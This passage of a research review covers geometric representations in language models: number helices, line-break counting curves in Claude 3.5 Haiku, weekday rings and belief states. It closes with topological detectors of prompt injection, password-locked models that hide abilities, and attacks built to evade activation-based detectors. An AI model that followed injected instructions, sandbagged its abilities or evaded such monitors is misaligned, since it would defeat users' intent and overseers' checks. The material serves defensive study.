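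Later work also complicates the picture of a single helix. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports strong components of periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, older kinds of language model and even word embeddings, but only some of these allow a linear classifier to recover a number's remainder. It proves that such components are necessary for this but not sufficient. A strong component of period 10 shows that part of the representation repeats every ten numbers, but the ten last digits may still lie too close together, compared with the other variation, to be separated. A frequency plot alone is therefore poor evidence of a usable circle.

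*The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds that the digits 0 and 9 lie far apart, not next to each other as on a clock face, and uses this to explain why models' errors are usually small shifts instead of jumps from 9 to 0. These errors are most likely when a sum is close to the point where a digit changes. The evidence comes from UMAP plots and probes, not interventions. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) suggests that separate groups of neurons for each decimal place may explain mistakes in a single digit. GPT-J and Llama 3.1 treat each number up to 99 as one token, so the helix result may not hold for models such as Gemma that read numbers digit by digit.

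### Line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lines in old emails and court rulings are often kept within a fixed width. To continue such text, a model must predict a line break when the next word won't fit. It receives only tokens, so it must compute how many characters the line already has, how long a line can be and how long the next word will be. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

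When averaged for each number of characters so far, from 1 to 150, the layer-2 activations formed a winding curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance. Ten directions from a sparse dictionary covered the curve, each active over its own range of counts, with wider ranges for larger counts. A linear probe after layer 1 could predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which on its own might suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line.

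A straight line would be a poor way to store so many counts. If neighbouring counts must be at least one unit apart to stand out from noise, a line starting at zero would put the largest count 150 units from the origin. Each layer also rescales its input to a standard length, which squeezes the points of a long line into a narrow range of angles. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would solve both problems but use 150 dimensions. Placing the counts on a curve is a compromise. A circle with 150 points one unit apart has a radius of about 24. A curve that winds once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third, with equal radius in each, needs six dimensions and stays only 11 units from the origin.

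Packing the curve into six dimensions makes the cosine similarity between two points ripple as they move apart. It falls to about $-0.44$, rises back to about zero and then falls again. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples among Haiku's representations of counts and call them ringing. The ripples also appear if one starts with points that resemble only their near neighbours and keeps only the largest waves that make up their table of similarities, as PCA does.

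The curve also makes comparison possible for an attention head. A head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each earlier one, and takes most information from the tokens where the dot product of the two is largest. Suppose that the query contains the current count $i$ and the key at the previous line break contains the line width $w$. If both lay on straight lines through the origin, the dot product would be proportional to $iw$. This just keeps growing with $i$, with no peak as the line fills up. If both are angles on a circle, the head can turn one of them by a fixed angle $\varphi$, and the dot product becomes proportional to

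$$\cos(\theta_i + \varphi - \theta_w).$$

This is largest when the count is a fixed number of characters short of the width, whatever the width. The same method works for a curve made of several circles, with a suitable rotation in each plane. Rotation is linear, so the head's weights can carry it out.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights line up each character count with a slightly larger line width. They showed this by training probes for count and width, then passing the probes' directions through one head's query and key weights. A comparison head from the same layer did not line them up this way. A single such head is not precise enough, since one of them gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. Haiku combines several heads with different rotations, and their outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve that represents the space remaining.

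The interventions confirm that these curves affect the model's line-break predictions. Removing the six-dimensional count subspace greatly increased the model's prediction error where the next token was a line break, and hardly affected other tokens. In one prompt, the line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". The researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count, which changed whether the model broke the line. Changing only the part of the activation in the six-dimensional subspace was enough. Similar interventions worked on the two-dimensional curve for space remaining.

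They also used their account to predict how to fool the model. The string "@@" marks the start of a section in listings of code changes, where it might make sense to restart the count. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt disrupted the prediction of a line break, and heads that normally focus on the previous line break also focused on "@@". They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly code symbols. Strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

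Together, these results are the strongest evidence among the four cases that a language model computes with a curve. But the interventions moved activations along the curves without straightening them, so the claim that the heads need the curvature depends on the analysis of their weights and the argument about dot products.

### Counting curves in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in models that anyone can download. It used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters, fitted a linear probe for the count at each layer, and applied PCA to the average activations at the best layer.

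| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe $R^2$ | Best layer | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across sizes | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

The stronger models had smooth, ordered curves, usually flatter than Haiku's and in later layers. But a curve is not enough for a model to predict line breaks well. The count was slightly easier to read from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, yet Pythia-160m predicted far fewer line breaks. T-Tech did no interventions, so it is unknown whether these curves guide the models' predictions. It also used only one line width, so the space remaining was always about 150 minus the count, and the experiment cannot tell a curve for one from a curve for the other.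 As with the years, a smooth PCA curve is also weak evidence by itself.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested whether attention heads rearrange other ordered quantities in a similar way, using bracket depth, code indentation, table position and number size in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. Their twist score measures how much a head's query weights change the relative distances between values, with 0 meaning no change. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models, and Qwen's high-scoring heads kept the levels mostly in order. For number size, Qwen's score was almost as high (0.72), but the order was largely lost, so a high twist score doesn't mean that a head is doing something useful with the order.

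It is unclear whether models represent bracket depth as a one-dimensional curve. Bassi and Tomar describe it as one because a single principal component accounts for over 90% of the variance between depths, but they also report that depths 2 to 10 have nearly identical average activations and that depth 0 stands apart. A model that distinguished only "inside brackets" from "outside" would produce much the same result. Their study also does not show whether the models use these shapes, because it measured the effect of patching on probes and not on the models' output.

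### Comparing two numbers

Hindupur and colleagues found a case where number representations lie along a curve, but a straight direction is enough for the model's computation. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts ending in, for example, "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model answered correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers. At layer 13, PCA showed the numbers along a curve. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a single direction at the first number. Swapping activations' positions along that direction gave the predicted answer in 94% of new cases. Position along this direction increases roughly in proportion to the number's logarithm.

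In one swap, the researchers took the value along this direction from a prompt comparing 99 and 61 and put it into a prompt comparing 12 and 61. The model then output 12 as the maximum. It treated the first number as larger, as in the 99 and 61 prompt, but copied the first number from its own prompt. The direction therefore affects which position the model copies from.

An attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. There the two sizes lie along nearly perpendicular directions (with a cosine of $-0.08$), and the relevant part of the activation is

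$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2),$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers and $f_1$ and $f_2$ mostly rise with them. A straight line in this plane separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is. The model does not simply read off which side of the line it is on. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to particular ranges of the two numbers, and six in layer 15 combine these partial results into an overall comparison. Freezing the 12 neurons greatly weakened the effect of swaps in the plane. With three numbers, the model again used one direction for each.

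*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) also finds ordered concepts along straight directions in a pretrained language model, with a separate subspace for each concept. The order was clearest for adjectives of size, from tiny to gigantic. For this result, the paper used probes but no interventions.

In their comparison study, Hindupur and colleagues show that one direction is enough to change the answer, but they do not claim that it is necessary. Their choice of numbers also favoured a simple representation. The two numbers in each intervention had different first digits and were more than 10 apart, so the tens digit alone could settle every comparison. Qwen may need more of the curve to compare 47 with 48.

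### What decides whether the curve is used

Haiku and Qwen both compare two numbers, but Qwen only has to find the larger one. For that it needs only the sign of their difference, which a weighted sum of one coordinate for each number can supply. Haiku's heads have to respond when the count is within a certain distance of the line width, and less on either side of that range. A dot product can produce this response if the points representing the two numbers lie on two suitably turned curves, but not if they lie on two straight lines through the origin.

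Haiku's last step supports this explanation. The model only has to determine whether the next word is longer than the remaining space, which again depends only on the sign of a difference. Gurnee and colleagues found that, late in the model, these two lengths lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary between "fits" and "doesn't fit" predicted real line breaks fairly well (an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This arrangement is much like the one in Qwen. The same model can therefore use strong curvature for one comparison and very little for another.

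Whether the network uses the shape also depends on which component does the computation. Attention scores depend on dot products, so a head can detect a near match only if the vectors are already arranged in a suitable shape. MLP neurons are nonlinear, so they can detect a near match even from values encoded along straight lines. Some layer-14 neurons in Qwen respond only when the two numbers being compared are close.

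Another reason addition uses circles is that they wrap around. For calculations with months, Llama 3.1 uses its existing mechanism for adding ordinary numbers instead of a circle of period 12, even though such a circle would seem to suit twelve months for the same reason. The shape of a concept's representation is therefore an unreliable guide to the calculation that follows, even when the concept and the calculation seem to match.

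Four cases in different models are too few to establish a rule, but researchers could test this explanation by straightening the curves. They would replace each number's activation with the nearest point on a straight line that keeps the numbers in order. Haiku's boundary heads should then stop detecting the end of a line of text, while Qwen should still tell 60 from 10.

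## Whether the points between the observed ones mean anything

As Engels and colleagues acknowledge, nothing lies "between" the seven clusters of the weekday ring, so researchers add the circle that joins them. A model might still use the space between Monday and Tuesday, perhaps to represent late Monday night or uncertainty about which of the two days a speaker meant, but if it doesn't, the ring is only seven points in a circular order.

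Gupta and colleagues call the stronger view the continuous manifold assumption. Let $c_0$ to $c_6$ be the average activations for Monday to Sunday, and let $\sigma(u)$ be a smooth closed curve that passes through them in order, so that

$$\sigma(d/7) = c_d.$$

The assumption is that the points of $\sigma$ between two days also represent something, namely values between those days. It should pass two tests:

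1. Ordinary inputs with an intermediate meaning should produce activations on the curve between the days.
2. If a researcher moves an activation there, the rest of the network should treat it as an intermediate value.

To pass the second test, the output should change at a fairly steady rate along the path and fit the intermediate value at each point. A gradual change is not enough. A transformer computes a continuous function of its activations, so small enough steps along any path change the output gradually, even if the path means nothing.

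### Shifted days and smooth steering

Engels and colleagues looked for intermediate values by giving Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early version of each day lay closer to the previous day on the ring, and the late version lay closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. They only plotted these points and did not test whether the model uses the shift or whether other modifiers produce it.

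They also moved activations at layer 5 to points across the plane of the ring, inside and outside it, and recorded which day the model ranked highest. The top-ranked day depended on the point's angle around the ring. But there are only seven possible days, so a model that divides the plane into seven slices would give the same result as one that responds continuously to the angle.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues make the most detailed case for continuity in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and took activations from layer 28 of 32. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged them for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages.

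They then fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output was a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The researchers took the square root of each probability, which made the straight-line distance between two lists a standard measure of how much the distributions differ. The outputs also formed a ring, because the model gives most of its remaining probability to the days next to its answer. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* describes these outputs as falling into seven clusters, so this curve is also fitted between them.

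Wurgaft and colleagues steered from one day to another by replacing the activation with 50 successive points along the curve, and averaged the results over 16 prompts. The most likely answer passed through the days in order. When they steered in a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes a group of unrelated tokens became more likely than any single day. They call this "teleportation".

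| Task | Match with output distances (curve / straight line) | Departure from natural outputs (curve / straight line) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 |

The first column of figures gives the correlation between distances among activations and distances along the output curve. The second measures how far the outputs strayed from that curve during steering, so lower is better. Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, these activations followed the original activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was poorest for ages, at 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line. The researchers conclude that both curves reflect the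 same conceptual structure.

The method also worked on surfaces. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long random walk over it. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface moved the model's predictions along the corresponding axis of the grid, with little change along the other axis.

These results are good evidence that the path from Monday to Friday follows the ring, but weaker evidence about the points between adjacent days. A path made of straight segments from each day to the next would also visit the days in order. As Gupta and colleagues point out, the correlations describe how the observed days are spaced, not what lies between them. Halfway from Monday to Tuesday, the model's output is a blend of the two names, which is a reasonable way to express uncertainty but does not represent a time between the two days.

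Bhalla and colleagues report similar smooth changes for colours and temperatures when they interpolate between average activations. *MAxBench* (2026) proposes a more systematic check, which samples points along a fitted curve, including those between the averages, and tests whether the model turns them into valid examples of the concept. This would detect a curve with points that produce nonsense, but a point between Monday and Tuesday would still pass if it produced "Monday", which is a valid day.

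### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve but intervened much earlier. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". At layer 2, they moved the weekday's activation around the ring, then measured the effect at the full stop. These sentences don't require the model to answer with one of the seven days. The seven weekday tokens together had a probability of about 2% at the full stop, compared with 74% at the answer position in Wurgaft and colleagues' questions.

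Moving a fixed distance around the ring had little effect on the output near each day and a large effect between days, so the output changed in seven steps over a full circuit. This contrast grew from layer to layer.

Flat stretches of this kind are called activation plateaus. Earlier studies had found that activations from real inputs often lie in regions where a small push makes little difference to later layers, with much more sensitive boundaries between them. Gupta and colleagues measured this sensitivity with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives

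$$J = \frac{\partial h_{28}}{\partial h_2},$$

where $h_2$ is the activation they move and $h_{28}$ is the later activation at the full stop. The overall size of $J$ gives the sensitivity to a push in an unspecified direction. It was lowest at the seven days, and the low regions extended outwards from the ring like spokes. The next table compares sensitivity between the days with sensitivity at them, so a value of 1 means no difference.

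| Direction of the push | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, the effect is large for movement around the ring and modest in other directions. It is nearly absent in GPT-2 XL. Seven distinct states therefore describe the two larger models better than they describe GPT-2 XL.

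The contrast with the smooth steering results comes from where the researchers intervened. Gupta and colleagues used the same arithmetic questions as Wurgaft and colleagues. They got steps when they steered the weekday in the question at layer 2, and a smooth change when they steered at the answer position at layer 28. Few layers remain after layer 28, so a blend of two activations there turns almost directly into a blend of two answers. At layer 2, the rest of the network can still move a blended activation towards one day or the other.

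The model's output scores for weekday names changed a great deal during steering, even though the names were very unlikely to come next, so the seven steps might only reflect that there are seven weekday tokens. When the researchers excluded 14 such tokens (each day with and without a leading space), the overall effect shrank substantially but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 other tokens showed the same pattern.

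Gupta and colleagues add that nobody fully understands what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations that real inputs produce. The fitted curve might also miss the true path between two days, although any steering along such a curve would have the same problem. Steps could also appear if the model stores a continuous angle that its later layers sort into seven categories. The first test, on natural inputs, can help rule this out.

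### Clock times, uncertainty and ordinary text

If the ring represented time continuously, changing the hour from noon to midnight should move a day's activation halfway to the next day, or about 26 degrees. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was 9pm on Monday" with 22 clock hours. Early hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. However, the shift was never more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty" caused shifts of about the same size.

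The model represents the hour, but mostly outside the plane of the ring. The first principal component separated the hours, while the ring lay in the second and third, and 99.8% of the variation between average activations for different hours was outside that plane.

The steering results are consistent with this. The researchers used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the model's average predicted hour, allowing for 625 ways of writing a time. Moving Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push along the difference between "late" and "early", with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. So the small shift that Engels and colleagues saw is real, but there is no sign that the model uses it to predict the time.

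Positions between days might instead represent uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", ranging from "always" one day and "never" the other to an even split. As the split became more even, the activations stayed at roughly the same angle but moved towards the centre of the ring, ending 21–27% closer to it than for "always" and "never". Once the other day became more likely, most activations lay along the line from the centre to that day. Averaging all the activations for an even split could give a misleading midpoint, because they form two clusters with little between them.

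This result is clearest for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the two clusters were too close to separate cleanly, which leaves some doubt about the gaps that matter most. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages, gave the same overall pattern.

In ordinary text, the gaps between days appear to be full because the preceding text moves all seven days together, though it hardly rotates them around the ring. The researchers took 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day, and used about a third of them to find the plane of the ring. In the other 32,799, the activations for a single day were spread over 0.65 ring radii, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. The researchers then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The spread fell to 0.23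 and seven separate clusters appeared.

This is strong evidence that common contexts do not produce positions between days. But a transformer of this kind processes text from left to right, and the excerpts stop at the weekday, so the experiment could not test phrases such as "Monday night", where the time of day comes after the weekday.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

There are only seven days of the week, so there is little reason for a model to represent anything between them. But a model that predicts well needs to represent many probabilities between 0 and 1.

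Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* using a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Their process, Mess3, has three states and three letters. It tends to stay in the same state, and each state usually emits its own letter. An observer sees only the letters, so the best predictions depend on the probability of each hidden state. These three probabilities, called the belief state, add up to 1, so every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state.

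If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting letter $x$ while moving from one state to another, then after seeing $x$ the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the entries. With the settings used in the experiment, an observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees the letter A should believe in the three states with probabilities of 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If the next letter is B, these become about 36%, 59% and 5%. Plotting the beliefs for all possible sequences gives an intricate fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

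The theory therefore predicted where each sequence would lie before anyone examined the network. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on these letters and used linear regression to look for the beliefs in its 64-dimensional residual stream. They found a plane in which the activations closely matched the fractal. The pattern also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and plotted the rest. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong sequences, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so regression alone could not have produced the fractal.

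A second process showed that the network represents more than its prediction of the next symbol. Some of the process's 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later symbols. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). Finding the belief states required combining the activations from all layers.

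The first test is easy for belief states to pass because ordinary inputs produce beliefs throughout the fractal. Shai and colleagues did not run the second test, but Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran it on the same Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. The result looked bad at first. Ordinary linear regression found directions that recovered the beliefs almost perfectly, but moving activations along them had virtually no effect on the output.

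The fault was in the regression. For each principal component, the weight that the regression assigns is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance of the component} + \lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression has no penalty, so a component that hardly varies can receive an enormous weight because of a tiny covariance. One component with almost no variance held over 90% of the total squared weight. With a suitable penalty, the regression was about 40 times less accurate at recovering beliefs, but its directions could steer the network. Emneby and colleagues moved the belief to 496 evenly spaced points across the triangle, and the predictions mostly changed as the theory required.

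This tests the points in between directly, because the grid covers the whole triangle and not just the beliefs that real sequences produce. A blend of outputs also means more here than it does for weekdays, because the correct prediction from a belief halfway between two others is exactly the average of their predictions. However, the intervention took place just before the output, so it tests how the network turns a belief into a prediction, not how it updates the belief. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) also tested mixtures of a true and a substituted belief, and concluded that its transformers had learned the relationship between beliefs and predictions instead of memorising particular cases.

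### Beliefs in language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same structure in six open language models that had not been trained on such processes. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Once the language models had seen enough letters to predict well, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers inserted a different belief over the last ten letters, the language models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

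The interventions worked best in the last third of the layers. After interventions in earlier layers, the models often returned to the original prediction, another sign that steering in late layers is the easier test. Balcells and colleagues also caution that they chose processes with low randomness, and that the change in predictions may come entirely from the part of the belief that determines the next letter.

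A good probe result does not guarantee a successful intervention in language models either. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that beliefs were easy to recover from OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, but interventions failed completely, even when they replaced the whole activation.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tried to make the training data more realistic. The researchers had a language model write ordinary text while they steered it along SAE directions that followed a hidden cycle of states. Transformers trained on this text learned the predicted belief geometry. The states formed a ring, but the ring was not the dominant structure and the leading principal components did not show it clearly. A belief could be just as hard to see in ordinary language, where many hidden variables operate at once.

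### Estimating an average

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity with a natural scale. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution.

The activations formed a curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, and another as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200. Lists with a mean of 350 produce activations between those for 300 and 400, whereas no real inputs correspond to the space between two weekdays. The theory behind this experiment was less specific than the theory for belief states, because it did not predict the shape of the curve.

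Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 without changing the standard deviation. Steering in a straight line towards the activations for 700 gave the right mean but a distribution that was much too wide. Steering along the fitted curve kept the standard deviation near 100. They used activations from the last layer, so this success has the same weakness as the smooth weekday steering. A related method that used probe directions worked only for means between about 300 and 500.

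The model sometimes leaves the curve when it updates its own estimate. When the mean of the list suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the distribution first widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Widening is sensible when recent numbers conflict with earlier ones, so a wide distribution halfway between two means is not necessarily unnatural. Steering along the curve is the right way to change only the mean, but it doesn't reproduce how the model updates its estimate.

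### Which concepts deserve the word "manifold"

The clearest case is the position of a car in a small video model that Wurgaft and colleagues trained. The car rolls back and forth in a valley, so ordinary frames show it at positions all along the track, and the activations for these frames follow a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along this curve, the model drew the car at the positions in between, but when they moved it in a straight line, the car blurred and then jumped. The generated frames are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation between the activation and output curves, because the researchers calculated the "output" positions from distances between activations, which partly guarantees a match.

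Belief states in small transformers and the estimated mean in Llama 3.2 also qualify, though interventions have mainly tested how the last layers read them. The Mess3 beliefs that real sequences produce form a fractal, which is not strictly a manifold. The triangle that contains them is a manifold, and the steering results suggest that the network can use most of it.

Colours, temperatures and ages are promising cases because they vary continuously and steering changes the output smoothly, but they still need the kind of early-layer tests that Gupta and colleagues ran on weekdays. Months and letters are discrete, like weekdays, so smooth steering near the output is not enough to show that the points between them mean anything.

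For weekdays, the evidence favours seven states arranged in a ring. The order is real and can affect the model's answers, but there is no good evidence that the arcs between the states mean anything. The sensitivity measurements would be more convincing with a positive control, such as the same test on the estimated mean. If the curve for the estimated mean also had plateaus at the values the researchers happened to average, plateaus would not be a sign of separate states.

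## Topological summaries as detectors of attacks and false answers

In several experiments, barcodes differ reliably between attacks and ordinary inputs, which is enough for detection even if the network never uses the shape they describe. It is much less clear that barcodes provide information that simpler measurements of the same activations don't.

### From a barcode to a classifier

A classifier needs the same number of inputs for every example, but one cloud may have 40 loops and another 400. Researchers usually replace each barcode with a fixed list of statistics. For the seven evenly spaced weekdays, a short list would record a mean 0-bar death of 0.868 and one loop with a bar length of 1.08.

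Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, use 41 statistics. Thirty-five of them are the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and quartiles of five quantities: the deaths of the 0-bars, and the births, deaths, lengths and birth-to-death ratios of the 1-bars. The other six are the number of bars, their total length and their persistent entropy, calculated separately for 0-bars and 1-bars. If $p_i$ is bar $i$'s share of the total length, the persistent entropy is

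$$E = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Persistent entropy is zero for a single bar and reaches its maximum of $\ln n$ when $n$ bars have equal lengths, so it tends to rise with the number of bars.

### Injected instructions and hidden abilities

Fay and colleagues studied two kinds of manipulation. In the first, a document that the model reads for a user contains an instruction from someone else, which may divert the model from the user's task. They took examples of this from TaskTracker, a dataset of more than 62,000 inputs that each combine a user's request with a retrieved text, either clean or containing an injected instruction. They recorded the activation at the last token in six models from the Phi-3, Mistral and Llama 3 families, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. For the second kind, they used versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

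At each layer, the researchers drew 64 random subsamples of activations from clean inputs and 64 from inputs with an injected instruction, with 4,096 activations in each subsample. They computed one barcode and one list of statistics per subsample. Many of the statistics were correlated, so they removed the largely redundant ones, leaving four to nine per layer in Mistral 7B. They then trained a logistic regression, which classifies by a weighted sum, on 70% of the lists and tested it on the rest. It labelled every test list correctly in all six models.

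The mean 0-bar death had the most influence on the result. It was higher for inputs with injected instructions, which also usually had fewer loops that appeared at larger scales and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression", although the activations are further apart than usual and only the barcode becomes simpler. Llama 3 70B, however, showed no consistent change in the number of loops, and in the last layer of the smallest Phi-3 model, injected instructions produced about 136 more loops.

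Classification was also perfect for the hidden abilities, but the pattern was less consistent between the models. In Mistral's last layer, loops appeared at much larger scales when the password had unlocked the ability, while in Llama's they appeared at larger scales when the ability stayed hidden. A detector that learned the direction of the effect from one model could therefore fail on the other. The password is a visible difference between the two sets of prompts, so a classifier can separate them without detecting that the model is hiding anything. The dataset also had only 3,347 questions, so a subsample of 4,096 would have to repeat some activations.

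### What the perfect score measures

The most influential statistic, the mean 0-bar death, measures the spacing between points rather than holes. Spacing could also explain why the loops appear at larger scales and last longer, since enlarging a point cloud has both effects. The lower entropy may only reflect the smaller number of loops. Rescaling cannot change that number, but a difference in density or intrinsic dimension might explain it.

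Fay and colleagues report that the 0-bar and 1-bar statistics were strongly correlated. They warn against concluding that loops are unimportant, but the correlation means that loops may add little information beyond the spacing. As a simpler measurement, they also subtracted a baseline activation from each input's activation and calculated the average cosine distance between the resulting vectors. In deeper layers, this distance was usually higher for injected instructions too, so at least some of the spread can be detected without a barcode.

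The comparison with linear methods is uneven because the barcode classifier labels a whole batch while the linear methods label single activations. The table gives their accuracy on Mistral 7B.

| Layer | Discriminant analysis, one activation | Logistic regression, one activation | Barcode, batch of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.870 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 16, 24 and 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

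Linear discriminant analysis looks for the direction that best separates two classes relative to their spread. It made almost no mistakes, even at layer 1. The barcode classifier did half a percentage point better there, but used 4,096 times as many activations for each decision.

Classifying a batch of inputs is much easier than classifying a single one. If the mean of some measurement differs between attacks and clean inputs by a tenth of its standard deviation, the best threshold would classify 52% of single inputs correctly, barely better than guessing. Averaging 4,096 independent inputs divides the standard deviation by 64, so the averages differ by 6.4 standard deviations and the best threshold is right 99.9% of the time. The mean 0-bar death is an average over thousands of points, so it benefits in much the same way.

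At layers 16 and 32 of Mistral, 30 smaller batches of 100 activations per class were also enough for perfect classification. This suggests a fairly large difference between the classes, but the method still requires batches of 100 inputs that are either all attacks or all clean. An overseer usually has to find one attack among many ordinary inputs, and a single attack in a batch of 4,096 would change only a few of the 4,095 finite 0-bars.

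The training and test batches also share most of their activations, because the split separated barcode summaries rather than inputs. The 64 subsamples of 4,096 activations add up to 262,144 draws per class, but the dataset has only about 62,000 inputs across both classes. If the classes are equal in size, two subsamples of the same class share about 540 activations on average, and more than 99% of the activations in a test batch also appear in at least one training batch. With so few statistics, the classifier probably did not memorise individual activations, but its score shows only that it can recognise new draws from the same two pools, not how it would do on new documents or new kinds of attack.

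The strong results at layer 1 suggest that wording may explain part of the difference. One layer allows little computation for detecting that an instruction conflicts with the user's request, but the activation can already reflect the text's vocabulary and length. Classification was perfect even in Mistral's first layer, where clean batches had only about four more loops than the others, compared with 155 more at layer 16.

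Fay and colleagues also tested attacks from a public competition, including some designed to evade a detector based on activations. They compared these with clean messages written by a language model, so the two sets may differ in style. At layer 16 of Mistral, the clean cloud had 12 loops and the attack cloud had 4. But the clean barcode had 64 0-bars and the attack barcode had 50, so the clouds had different numbers of distinct points, and smaller clouds tend to have fewer loops. The mean 0-bar death was lower for the attacks, the reverse of the main result, although the median was higher. The researchers attribute the lower mean to a few attack activations that lay very close together. The loops were also short-lived. The median death was 1.03 times the median birth in the clean cloud and 1.02 times in the attack cloud, whereas Damrich and colleagues counted a loop only if its death was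 at least 1.25 times its birth.

### Barcodes as descriptions

Fay and colleagues present barcodes as a complement to linear detectors. They acknowledge that linear probes separate the two classes well, and aim to describe how the classes differ geometrically. This is a reasonable aim, because a direction in Mistral's activation space has no obvious counterpart in Llama's, whereas one can compare the spacing of points and the number of loops in both. But if the main difference is that one class's activations are more spread out, the average distance between them would describe that difference more simply.

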